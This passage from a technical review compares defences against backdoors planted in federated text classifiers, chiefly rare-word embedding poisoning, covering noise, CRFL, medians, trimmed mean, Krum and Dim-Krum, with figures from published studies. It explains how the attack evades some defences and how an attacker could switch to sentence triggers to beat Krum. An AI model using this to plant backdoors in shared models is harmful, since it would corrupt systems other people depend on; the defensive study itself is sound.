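A single malicious update, clipped to 0.5 and averaged over ten clients, moves the row by up to 0.05 in that direction, about fourteen times as far.

Across all 768 numbers, the noise moves the row by a total of almost 0.1, which is more than 0.0035. But this movement is spread over 768 independent directions, and nearly all of it is at right angles to the attacker's change, so the poisoned component stays almost the same. To match one malicious update along the backdoor's direction, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.007 per round, seven times the level at which Yoo and Kwak already saw performance on the main task drop.

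These figures are illustrative, not measured. If the server adds the noise before applying momentum, momentum would not make the defence effective, because it would amplify the malicious change as well as the noise. Noise at right angles to the attacker's change could also weaken the backdoor somewhat, since a neural network responds to more than one direction. However, the server adds the same noise to every other parameter, and the useful ones are no better protected from it than the trigger word's embedding row.

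Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a similar trade-off for their sentence-completion attacks. The clipping bounds and noise levels that stopped the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Their attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, and still reached 25% success with noise of 0.1.

### Stronger noise and its cost

The defence is more effective with enough noise to meet a real privacy target. When Naseri and colleagues had the server train the tweet classifier with $\varepsilon = 2.2$, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 95% to 15%. Accuracy on ordinary tweets also fell, from around 80% to around 55%, which is barely better than guessing between two labels. On Reddit, with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, next-word accuracy fell by fewer points, from only about 20% to 16%, but the three backdoors still succeeded 39% to 50% of the time.

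The defence also depends on who adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each client adds it during its own training, so the server never sees the exact update, but a malicious client can skip this step. When Naseri and colleagues let the attackers do so, ordinary accuracy fell and the backdoor became stronger than with no defence, because only the honest clients had weakened their contributions.

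*Evaluating differential privacy on language processing federated learning* (Van Opstal, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, tested weak differential privacy on AgNews with non-IID data. A malicious client put the word "placeholder" in front of half its training texts. Where clients' data differed most, the backdoor succeeded on average 6.75% of the time without a defence and 7.59% with a bound of 0.5 and noise of 0.01. These averages do not support the thesis's conclusion that those settings worked best and reduced the backdoor. The experiment adds little evidence because the backdoor rarely succeeded even without a defence, and the model classified fewer than half the news items correctly.

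### CRFL: clipping the global model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) clips the global model instead of the updates. In each round, the server averages the updates and adds the result to the model. If the vector of all the model's parameters is longer than a bound $\rho_t$, the server scales it down to that length. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter and sends the model out. After the last round, it clips without adding noise. To classify an input, it uses a vote called smoothing, in which it makes many noisy copies of the final model (1,000 in the experiments) and takes the label that most of them output.

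The method comes with a certificate, which is its main attraction. For a given test input, the server can calculate a radius $r$. If the attackers altered each poisoned training example by less than $r$, the vote is guaranteed to give the same label as it would have with clean training data. In simplified notation, the radius is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{-\sigma^2 \log\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}{2 R L^2 \sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i^2 \, \prod_{t} \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\right)}}$$

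Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are bounds on the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up, $\sigma$ is the noise in the attack round, and $R$ is the number of attackers. $L$ measures how sharply the training gradient changes with the data. $c_i$ combines attacker $i$'s weight in the average, the factor by which it scales its update, its number of training steps, its learning rate and the fraction of its data that is poisoned. The radius grows with a clearer majority in the vote and more noise, and shrinks with stronger or more numerous attackers.

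The product in the denominator covers the clean rounds after the attack, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each factor is below 1, so every clean round enlarges the radius in principle, but in practice the effect disappears when the noise is small compared with the bound. At $\rho_t/\sigma_t = 200$, the factor differs from 1 by far less than a computer can normally represent.

The guarantee depends on conditions that the rare-word attack does not meet. The loss function must be convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and the proof assumes that all attackers act in the same single round and train honestly afterwards. Xie and colleagues suggest that the analysis could extend to repeated attacks. They tested the method on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, using loan records and handwritten characters. They describe calculating $L$ efficiently for general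 neural networks as an open problem. The certificate also measures an attack by how much it changes the training data, which does not limit an attacker who edits an embedding row directly.

### CRFL's result on the rare-word attack

CRFL can still serve as a practical defence without its certificate, and it clearly weakened the backdoor in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The rare-word attack's average success rate fell from 99.40% under plain averaging to 46.28% with CRFL, while clean accuracy fell from 87.60% to 85.10%. This is a large improvement for a 2.5-point loss of accuracy, but a trigger that works nearly half the time is still a serious problem.

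The reduction cannot be attributed to noise alone. Zhang and colleagues first combined the updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, then added noise of 0.01 and clipped the model. Xie and colleagues treat the geometric median as an optional replacement for averaging. By itself, the geometric median left the rare-word attack's success rate at 92.28%, so most of the reduction came after the noise and clipping were added. No run added only the noise or only the clipping, so their individual contributions are unknown.

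The settings suggest that clipping the whole model may have done much of the work. The bound was $0.05t + 2$ in round $t$, so it never exceeded 3.5 in a 30-round run. The embedding table alone contained 7.5 million numbers, and noise of 0.01 on each of them has a total length of

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{7{,}500{,}000} \approx 27$$

If the server applied the bound to all parameters together, as the description indicates, it must have shrunk every parameter to about an eighth of its size or less in each round. Honest clients, which trained on 10,000 examples per round, could rebuild the parameters that their texts used, but they would not rebuild the trigger's row because their texts never used it. Clipping the global model would therefore remove old poison from that row over successive rounds, which clipping the updates cannot do.

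On this reading, the attacker's success came mainly from its most recent updates. Zhang and colleagues had the attacker take part in every round and applied neither clipping nor noise in the last round, so its final update entered the finished model at full strength. An attacker who takes part in only one round in ten might do much worse against CRFL. Neither study reports that test, and this explanation is only inferred from the experimental settings.

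The results also varied widely between datasets. Across the rare-word attack and three other text backdoors, the average success rate under CRFL was 26.90% on AgNews but 82.25% on SST-2. CRFL can also reduce accuracy by much more than 2.5 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients holding non-IID data, where it reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. They excluded it from their further tests as impractical for production use.

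## Taking the median of each parameter

Clipping shrinks a malicious update, but the server still includes what is left in the average. For each parameter, the server can instead take the median, or middle value, of the clients' changes. One extreme value can shift an average a lot but has little effect on a median.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed this rule for training across many machines, some of which are Byzantine, meaning that they can send any message, know the whole system and work together. For updates $u^1, \dots, u^m$ from $m$ clients, the coordinate-wise median is the vector $g$ whose $k$-th number is

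$$g_k = \operatorname{med}\{u_k^1, \dots, u_k^m\}$$

The server takes a separate median for every parameter. With an even number of clients, the median is the average of the two middle values.

### Why rarity now works against the attacker

In a round with ten clients, the attacker might send 0.8 for one coordinate of the trigger's embedding row, while the nine honest clients send −0.002, −0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The mean is 0.08. The median is 0, because the fifth and sixth values in order of size are both 0. If the attacker sent 800 instead, the mean would rise to 80 and the median would still be 0.

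When the server averages updates, a rare word suits the attacker because the honest clients send zeros for its embedding, which shrink the attacker's change but do not reverse it. When the server takes the median, those zeros remove the change, because nine of the ten values for each coordinate are zero. Server momentum does not help the attacker either, since there is no change to carry forward.

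The attacker has more influence over a parameter that honest clients do change. Suppose the changes from nine honest clients run from −0.04 to 0.04 in steps of 0.01, so their median is 0. Adding the attacker's change of 0.8 makes the two middle values 0 and 0.01, which moves the median to 0.005. This shift is small, but the attacker can choose its direction and repeat it in every such parameter and every round.

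The theory gives the same picture. For strongly convex losses, which have a single well-defined minimum, Yin and colleagues showed that training with the median ends within an error of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of Byzantine machines and $n$ is the number of examples on each machine. The attackers contribute the first term. Its factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ reflects how much honest machines differ from one another because each has only $n$ examples. On the row of a word that no honest client uses, honest clients do not differ at all, and the attacker has nothing to hide behind.

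Small shifts in individual parameters can add up over a large model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of the coordinate-wise median grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the best possible rules avoid this growth. An attacker facing the median should therefore spread the backdoor over many parameters that honest clients also change. Rare embedding poisoning instead concentrates it in the embeddings of a few rare words, which few honest clients change.

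### The test in which the median worked

Yoo and Kwak found that the median stopped the backdoor when the attacker controlled what they consider a realistic share of clients. They plot the results without giving the numbers. The backdoor's success rate increased noticeably when they raised the attacker's share to 20%, but they regard controlling that many clients as infeasible in normal circumstances.

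The defence probably weakens at 20% because the server sometimes draws several attackers in the same round. If five of the ten clients in a round are malicious and all send 0.8, the two middle values are 0 and 0.8, so the coordinate moves by 0.4. This is five times the change a lone attacker causes under averaging, and momentum then adds to it. When 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten at random, five or more attackers appear together in about one round in 40. A 50-round run therefore has roughly a 70% chance of at least one such round. With 10 malicious clients, such a round occurs only about once in 1,500.

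The main drawback Yoo and Kwak report is speed. Over 100 rounds, training with the median took four to five times as long as with the mean, even though they took medians only in the embedding layer and averaged everything else. Their preliminary analysis showed that this restriction did not weaken the defence, which makes sense because the attack changes only the embedding layer.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the median and trimmed mean as computationally fast. The two descriptions are compatible if the 2018 paper is comparing them with more elaborate robust estimators, since a median is still slower than a sum. DistilBERT's embedding table has about 23 million numbers, and the server has to find the median of ten values for each one. A better implementation could skip much of this work. If more than half the clients leave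 a row unchanged, its median update is zero, and this should hold for much of the vocabulary in a round of short texts. Yoo and Kwak call for efficient implementations.

### The test in which it failed

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with one malicious client in ten. Under the median, the rare-word attack still succeeded 80.73% of the time. They also tested three attacks that poison the malicious client's training data. The first uses a rare word as its trigger, the second uses the sentence "I watched this 3d movie", and the third uses a particular sentence structure. The table gives average success rates over their four datasets.

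| Attack | Plain averaging | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare embedding poisoning | 99.40% | 80.73% | 92.28% |
| Rare word, data poisoning | 99.17% | 87.78% | 95.98% |
| Trigger sentence | 100.0% | 99.85% | 99.98% |
| Sentence structure | 78.83% | 60.10% | 64.17% |

The result for the trigger sentence is consistent with the theory. The sentence consists of ordinary words, so training on it changes parameters that every client uses, and the attacker can shift each of them a little. An attacker who knows that the server uses the median could switch to such a trigger.

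The 80.73% is much harder to explain. If nine clients send zero for a coordinate, its median is zero in every round, so the trigger's row is unchanged after 30 rounds. Either the honest clients changed that row in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, or the malicious client changed more than the row, or the code did something the paper does not describe. The paper says the attack manipulates only the trigger word's embedding. It does not say whether the trigger words were in the model's vocabulary or how the embeddings were initialised, and it gives no link to code. Yoo and Kwak promised to release their code on acceptance. The explanations below are conjectures, and the published numbers count against some of them.

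### What could explain the difference

The most visible difference is that Zhang and colleagues' attacker took part in every round, while the other study's took part in only a few. This matters only if honest clients also change the row in varying directions. If the median change is zero in every round, the total after thirty rounds is still zero. With the spread of changes in the earlier example, an attacker present in all thirty rounds could move a coordinate by 0.005 × 30 = 0.15. Without momentum, an attacker present in five rounds would move it by only 0.025.

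The two teams also applied the median to different parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a rule for the whole update. This should make no direct difference, because the median of a coordinate in the trigger's row does not depend on what the server does with the rest of the model.

Yoo and Kwak started from a pretrained model, whereas the small convolutional network may have started with random embeddings. This difference does not explain the result by itself either, because a row that no honest text uses has a zero gradient in both cases. Starting from scratch would matter for words that honest clients do use, because their rows would still change a lot during training. Zhang and colleagues' clients also trained with a learning rate of 0.001, twenty times the rate in Yoo and Kwak's study. Larger and more varied honest changes would give the attacker more room to move the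 median.

Another possibility is that "cf" was not in the model's 25,000-word vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues replaced every word outside that vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which has its own embedding row, so the attacker would in effect have poisoned the row for all unknown words. Honest clients update that row whenever their texts contain a misspelling or an unusual name, so the median would no longer be zero.

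The accuracy figures make this unlikely. A 200-word film review will often contain at least one word outside a vocabulary of 25,000, and every such review would set off the backdoor. Clean accuracy should have fallen sharply, but under the median it was 86.76% with the attack and 86.61% without it. The explanation also fails on SST-2, whose short sentences contain fewer than 20,000 distinct words in total. A vocabulary built from them would have room for every word, so honest clients would have no unknown words to train the row with.

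The triggers may also have been in the vocabulary because honest clients' texts contained them. Programmers often build a vocabulary from the most frequent words in the training data. If Zhang and colleagues did this, any trigger in the vocabulary occurred in that data. A word that occurs 12 times in 25,000 reviews is too rare to affect clean accuracy, but if the reviews are divided at random among ten clients, about seven clients will have it. Honest clients would then change the trigger's row, each in a slightly different direction, and an attacker who took part in every round could exploit the spread in their updates.

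This is the most plausible explanation for the datasets with longer texts, but it does not fit SST-2 well, where short sentences give such words little chance to appear. The median did almost nothing there. Averaged over the four attacks, the success rate on SST-2 was 94.56% under the median and 95.46% under plain averaging. Since none of the other three attacks can have exceeded 100%, the rare-word attack must have succeeded at least

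$$4 \times 94.56 - 3 \times 100 \approx 78$$

per cent of the time on SST-2. None of the known differences in design accounts for that figure, which makes an undocumented detail of the code a serious possibility.

A repeat of the experiment could largely settle the matter if it recorded how many honest clients change the trigger's row in each round, and by how much. A server that receives individual updates can also count the clients that change each row during live training. If fewer than half change a row, the median, by definition, leaves it exactly as it was.

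### The geometric median

The coordinate-wise median has a close relative that gives the attacker much more room. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, proposed combining the clients' models with the geometric median, which Zhang and colleagues also used as the first step of CRFL. As *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) sets out, the two medians correspond to different measures of distance:

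$$\text{geometric: } \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert z - u^i \rVert_2 \qquad \text{coordinate-wise: } \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert z - u^i \rVert_1$$

The distance on the left is the ordinary straight-line distance. The one on the right is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, so the server can minimise it one coordinate at a time. The server has to minimise the straight-line distance over all the coordinates together, and it gives each client a single weight for its whole update.

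Pillutla and colleagues compute the geometric median by repeated averaging. The server starts from a first guess $z$, weights each client by one divided by its distance from $z$ (with a small minimum distance to prevent division by zero), takes the weighted average as the new $z$, and repeats. They found that three passes were enough in practice.

Suppose that every honest update lies at a distance of 1 from the centre, and that a malicious client adds to an equally long honest update a trigger change that is also of length 1. The two parts involve different numbers, so the malicious update lies at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and gets a weight of 0.71, compared with 1 for the others. Its share of the result is

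$$\frac{0.71}{9 + 0.71} \approx 7.3\%$$

instead of 10%. The server then applies this share to the trigger's row, even though every other client sent zero for it. An attacker who attends every round and always aims for the same final value would cover about 0.72 of an intended 0.8 in 30 rounds, compared with 0.77 under plain averaging. This illustrative arithmetic agrees with the small drop in success from 99.40% to 92.28%.

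The geometric median stays within a bounded distance of the honest updates as long as corrupted clients hold less than half the total weight, whatever those clients send. A backdoor in one embedding row can fit within that distance. Pillutla and colleagues tested the geometric median against corrupted data, such as reversed text from Shakespeare's plays, and against malicious clients whose updates reversed the average, but not against backdoors. When the average was reversed, plain averaging diverged in nearly all runs, while training with the geometric median still converged.

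### What the median costs honest users

The coordinate-wise median ignores any change that only a minority of clients make, even an honest one. Suppose four of the ten clients in a round work in hospitals and write about a new drug. For one coordinate of the drug name's row, they send 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, and the other six send 0. Averaging would give 0.02, and over many rounds the model would learn the word. But the median is 0, so the model never learns it if the mix of clients stays the same.

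Random sampling helps only a little. If 30% of all clients use a word, at least five of the ten clients in a round will use it about 15% of the time. If 10% use it, this happens in less than 0.2% of rounds. When exactly five clients in a round use the word, the median passes on at most half of the smallest of their changes, and only if all five change the coordinate in the same direction.

Yin and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this situation. They assume that all machines draw their data from the same distribution, so a word cannot be common among some clients and absent among the rest. Their result for the median also requires a limit on each coordinate's absolute skewness, a measure of how lopsided its values are:

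$$\gamma(X) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|X - \mathbb{E}X|^3}{\operatorname{Var}(X)^{3/2}}$$

If a coordinate's gradient is zero except in a fraction $p$ of examples, where it has a fixed value, its absolute skewness is roughly $1/\sqrt{p}$. For a word that appears in one example out of 10,000, that is about 100. The guarantee weakens as the limit on skewness rises, so very rare words in the vocabulary weaken it.

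The loss barely shows in standard accuracy tests. In Zhang and colleagues' runs without an attacker, switching from the mean to the median lowered accuracy from 87.58% to 86.61%. But their clients had IID data, so no group had its own vocabulary, and words that few people use make up little of any test set. The harm is probably smaller in a pretrained model, which already has usable embeddings for most words, than in one that starts with random embeddings, though both would learn new names and slang less well.

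### The trimmed mean as a compromise

Yin and colleagues also analysed the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. If the server discards a fraction $\beta$ at each end and $U_k$ contains the values that remain for parameter $k$, the result is

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1 - 2\beta)\,m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and the ten values from the first example, the server discards 0.8 and −0.002. The other eight average 0.00025, which removes the backdoor. The hospital word keeps much more of its update than under the median. The server discards 0.06 and one of the zeros, and the rest average 0.0175, only slightly less than the full mean of 0.02. A word that only one client in the round uses still gets no update.

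The protection fails when the attackers in a round outnumber the values discarded at one end. If two clients send 0.8, trimming one value at each end leaves the other 0.8, and the coordinate moves by about 0.1, compared with 0.16 under plain averaging. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 removes both values but also discards updates to words that only two clients use. With ten clients, $\beta = 0.4$ leaves only the two middle values, so the trimmed mean becomes the median.

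A server that expects few attackers could therefore choose a small $\beta$ for the trimmed mean and accept that malicious updates will occasionally survive trimming. In a large population where 1% of clients are malicious, two or more appear among ten sampled clients in about one round in 230. Five or more, the number needed to shift the median of a word nobody else uses, appear in about one round in 40 million. The effects of the surviving updates could accumulate over a long training run, since honest clients do not reverse changes to the trigger's row. Neither Yoo and Kwak nor Zhang and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, so its suitability against the rare-word attack is inferred from this arithmetic.

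*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested both rules against a different backdoor, in models that predict engine wear from sensor readings. With only four clients, trimming one value at each end is the same as taking the median, and it reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 99.9% to 92.6%. Sensor models have no rows that honest clients leave unchanged, so this failure is weak evidence about how the rules would handle a backdoor in a rare word's embedding.

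Text studies disagree about other robust rules as well. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025), IRLS, a rule that repeatedly lowers the weight of values far from the rest, reduced a backdoor's success on AgNews by 56.3% with IID data and by 79.0% with non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that weights clients by how far they deviate, but on AgNews it lowered the average success of their four attacks only from 88.72% to 87.73%.

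## Discarding suspicious clients: Krum, Multi-Krum and Dim-Krum

The median takes every client's update into account in every round. A server can instead compare whole updates with one another and leave out the clients whose updates are least like the rest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule of this kind, called Krum.

### How Krum chooses an update

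The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious. It measures the straight-line distance between every pair of updates. Then, for each client, it finds the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to that client's own and adds up the squared distances to them:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u^i - u^j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

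In a simple example, five clients, one of them malicious, send the single-number updates 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 5.0. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update of 1.1 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while the update of 5.0 scores 3.4² + 3.7² = 25.25. The server therefore moves the model by 1.1, whereas averaging would have moved it by 2.0.

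The score leaves out distant updates because including them would let two attackers defeat it together. One could send an extreme update that drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other could send exactly that average. The average has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates, so the second attacker's update would be selected.

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so in the example with $m = 3$ it would average 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Both rules need the distance between every pair of updates, which means 45 distances for ten clients and 4,950 for a hundred.

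Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if $2f + 2 < n$, honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, and their gradients do not scatter too widely. With ten clients and one attacker, the typical scatter has to stay below about a fifth of the true gradient's length. Multi-Krum had no such proof until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one, although they note that practitioners already preferred it to Krum. They rate a rule by the worst ratio an attacker can force between the squared error of the result and the variance of the honest updates:

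$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F - \bar{u}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert u^i - \bar{u}_S \rVert^2}$$

Here $F$ is the server's result, $S$ is the set of honest clients, and $\bar{u}_S$ is the average of their updates. For ten clients and one attacker, the bounds on this ratio are 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum, and 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it keeps nine updates.

The error these guarantees allow grows with the differences among honest clients. If honest updates typically lie 0.5 from their average, a ratio of 2.6 allows errors of length up to $\sqrt{2.6 \times 0.25} \approx 0.81$. A backdoor in one word's embedding could fit within that limit.

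### How a trigger change hides

Suppose that every client's update has length 0.5 and that any two of them lie at right angles, as unrelated directions nearly do in a space with millions of dimensions. Two honest updates are then

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$$

apart. A malicious client trains honestly and then moves the trigger's embedding row by 0.2. No other client changes that row, so the malicious update lies

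$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.73$$

from each honest one. That is only 4% further away. An honest client whose update happens to be 10% longer than the others lies 0.74 from them and looks more suspicious than the attacker.

A large trigger change is much easier to spot. If the row moves by 1.2, the distance rises to 1.39, almost twice the normal value. Krum therefore works against rare embedding poisoning when the attacker needs a change large compared with ordinary differences between clients.

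When the server cannot tell the malicious client from the others, discarding clients does not reduce the attacker's average influence. With ten clients, Krum applies the malicious update at full strength in about one round out of ten. Multi-Krum, if it keeps six updates, includes the malicious one in six rounds out of ten, at a sixth of its strength. Both average a tenth of the malicious update per round, the same as plain averaging. Krum may even be worse for a rare word, because one full-strength update can install the backdoor and later honest updates do not change that word's embedding. An attacker present in 30 rounds would have a 96% chance of being chosen by Krum at least once.

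*Cronus* (2019) describes an extreme version of this weakness, which El Mhamdi and colleagues discovered. Small differences between honest updates on every parameter add up to a large distance, so an attacker who knows those updates can send their average with one parameter set to a large value. Krum may accept this update because it compares whole updates rather than individual parameters.

El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, which filters clients first and then individual parameter values. According to *FedGraM* (2025), the server repeatedly runs a rule such as Krum, each time moving one update into a selected group, until the group has $n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to it.

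Under Bulyan with ten clients and $f = 1$, the server selects eight updates and averages six values per parameter. If no honest client uses the trigger word, at least seven of the eight values for each parameter in its embedding row are zero. The six values closest to the median are then all zero, so the row does not change even if the first step selected the malicious client's update. But like the median, Bulyan drops most of what only a few honest clients have learned. It also needs more than $4f$ clients, so ten clients per round are too few to defend against three attackers.

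### The tests of Krum and Multi-Krum

Yoo and Kwak found that Multi-Krum prevented the rare-word backdoor as long as attackers made up less than 10% of all clients. It lowered clean accuracy by about 7 percentage points, even when the server rejected only a few clients. Training took 1.8 times as long as with plain averaging, but was still much faster than with their median aggregation.

The 10% limit is plausible given how the server samples clients. With 1 malicious client among 100, no round can contain two malicious clients. With 10 among 100, about one round in four contains at least two, and about one in 17 contains three or more. Updates from malicious clients that send the same trigger change are no further apart than those from honest clients, so they improve one another's scores.

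Zhang and colleagues also found that Krum stopped the attack, but with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. Krum reduced the success rate of rare embedding poisoning from 99.40% under plain averaging to 11.49%, close to the rate for a model with no backdoor. Clean accuracy was 86.67%, less than one percentage point below plain averaging. With a recurrent network, the success rate under Krum was 11.35%.

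The difference in lost accuracy probably comes from the clients' data. With Yoo and Kwak's non-IID data, an honest client with an unusual mix of topics would send an unusual update, and the server would discard it, losing what the client had learned about those topics. Zhang and colleagues used IID data, so the server lost little by ignoring some clients. When they gave their clients non-IID data, Krum's clean accuracy fell to 81.67%, compared with 85.40% for plain averaging.

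They also tested three rules that reduce a suspicious client's weight without removing it. FoolsGold, which adjusts weights by how similar the clients' updates are, left the rare-word attack's success rate at 99.57%. ResidualBase, which gives less weight to clients that deviate from the others, left it at 93.75%. AAA, which learns the weights from examples of attacks, left it at 86.02%.

Krum did much worse once the attacker spread the backdoor beyond the embedding table. The next table gives average success rates over four datasets for Krum and Dim-Krum, the variant that Zhang and colleagues designed in response.

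| Attack | Krum | Dim-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare embedding poisoning | 11.49% | 13.22% |
| Rare word, data poisoning | 64.20% | 15.29% |
| Trigger sentence, data poisoning | 97.45% | 22.16% |
| Sentence structure, data poisoning | 41.64% | 22.90% |
| Average | 53.69% | 18.39% |

The data-poisoning attacks create the backdoor through many small changes, mostly to parameters that honest clients also change. The attack that used a trigger sentence almost completely defeated Krum. Although data poisoning gives the attacker less control, it was more effective against Krum than rare embedding poisoning was. An operator who adopts Krum because it stops rare embedding poisoning can expect attackers to switch to data poisoning.

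Zhang and colleagues examined the distances to see why. When the backdoor was a rare word learned by data poisoning, the malicious client's total distance to its neighbours was smaller than the median client's, so its update looked more normal than a typical honest one. For backdoors in models that recognise handwritten digits, the malicious client's total was far above the median. The difference may be because a backdoor in text is easy to learn, so the examples that contain it soon stop producing large gradients and the malicious client's update is shorter.

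### Why some coordinates reveal more than all of them

Dim-Krum rests on a calculation of how often a poisoned value looks more normal than a clean one. Consider a single parameter. Honest changes follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the malicious client's change follows the same distribution shifted by $\Delta$. A detection error occurs when the malicious value is closer to $\mu$ than the honest value. Zhang and colleagues show that its probability is

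$$P_{\text{error}} = 2\,\Phi(a)\,\Phi(-a), \qquad a = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

To see why, call the malicious value $b$ and the honest value $c$. The difference between their squared distances from $\mu$ factorises:

$$(b - \mu)^2 - (c - \mu)^2 = (b - c)(b + c - 2\mu)$$

Both factors are independent and normal, with mean $\Delta$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. Each is negative with probability $\Phi(-a)$. The malicious value is closer to $\mu$ when exactly one factor is negative, which can happen in two ways.

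With no shift, the error probability is 50%. When the shift equals one standard deviation, $a$ is about 0.71 and the error probability is 36%. At three standard deviations, the error probability is about 3%. Detection therefore depends on the size of the shift relative to the ordinary variation between clients, and Zhang and colleagues found that this ratio is lower for text backdoors than for image ones.

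For a set of parameters, they derive an upper bound:

$$P_{\text{error}} < \frac{4 \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(\sigma_i^2 + \Delta_i^2)}{\left(\sum_i \Delta_i^2\right)^2}$$

Including a parameter that the backdoor does not shift increases the numerator but leaves the denominator unchanged. The server should therefore compare clients only on the parameters where the shift is large.

The bound is a poor guide to actual error rates because the proof treats the parameters as independent. For the trigger change of 0.2 in the earlier example, in a model with 7.5 million parameters, the bound is about 0.002%, so ordinary Krum would almost certainly detect the attack. In practice, a client with unusual data changes many parameters together, and this variation does not average out. Zhang and colleagues offer the normal distribution only as an illustration. The general point about irrelevant parameters still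 holds, and their experiments test it directly.

### How Dim-Krum works

For each pair of clients, the server finds the 0.1% of parameters on which their updates differ most. It defines the distance between the clients as the average absolute difference over those parameters alone:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{l \in T_{ij}} \left| u_l^i - u_l^j \right|$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the set of selected parameters and $K$ is their number. From there it proceeds much as in Multi-Krum. With ten clients, it adds up each client's distances to its five nearest neighbours, finds the client with the lowest total, and averages that client's update with those of its five neighbours.

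The earlier example shows how much this can help. If the differences between two honest clients follow a bell curve across 7.5 million parameters, the largest 7,500 average about 0.00092. A trigger change of length 0.2, spread evenly over a row of 300 numbers, adds 300 differences of about 0.0115 each, which raises the average to about 0.00135. The malicious client then looks 47% further away, compared with 4% when the server uses the whole update. The real gain is probably smaller, because honest updates contain more large differences than a bell curve would.

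In each round, Dim-Krum also adds nine tenths of a client's previous score to its new one. If a malicious client scores slightly above the others every round, its excess builds up towards ten times the single-round value, while random fluctuations that are independent between rounds grow only about 2.3-fold.

This requires the server to recognise clients across rounds and receive updates from them often. If clients are sampled at random, as in Yoo and Kwak's defence tests, the server would have only a few earlier scores to use.

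The last component is adaptive noise. After averaging the kept updates, the server adds random noise to each parameter, except in the final round. The noise has five times the standard deviation of the kept clients' changes to that parameter, so it is strongest where those changes vary most.

If all six kept clients leave a rare word's row unchanged, the server adds no noise to it. If the attacker is among the six and changes a number in the row by $\Delta$ while the other five leave it unchanged, averaging shrinks the change to $\Delta/6$, or about $0.17\Delta$. The standard deviation across the six clients is about $0.37\Delta$, so the noise is about $1.9\Delta$, eleven times the averaged change. The noise is concentrated on the poisoned row, whereas weak differential privacy adds noise uniformly. But it cannot remove an old backdoor, because the server stops adding noise once the kept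 clients agree again.

### What Dim-Krum achieved

Dim-Krum was no better than Krum against rare embedding poisoning. The attack's success rate was 13.22% with Dim-Krum and 11.49% with Krum. Both are near the level expected without a backdoor, and that level may be higher for Dim-Krum because its models were less accurate. Dim-Krum did better than Krum against the other three attacks, but its clean accuracy averaged 84.59%, about 2 points lower than the 86.66% for plain averaging.

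Results varied between datasets. Averaged over the four attacks, the success rate was 3.19% on AgNews and 32.65% on SST-2.

Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and tested the result against the trigger sentence.

| Version | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full Dim-Krum (0.1% of parameters) | 22.16% | 84.62% |
| 0.01% of parameters | 18.72% | 84.60% |
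| 1% of parameters | 48.07% | 84.66% |
| 10% of parameters | 89.10% | 84.50% |
| All parameters | 99.91% | 84.27% |
| No memory | 52.86% | 84.68% |
| No noise | 64.17% | 86.76% |
| Adaptive noise doubled | 21.22% | 80.41% |
| Same noise (0.5) on every parameter | 25.34% | 67.09% |

The choice of parameters matters most. Memory and noise together gave no protection when all parameters were included. The noise accounts for the whole loss of accuracy, since the version without it scored 86.76%, close to Krum's 86.82% against the same attack. Uniform noise weakened the backdoor almost as much as adaptive noise only at a level that ruined the classifier.

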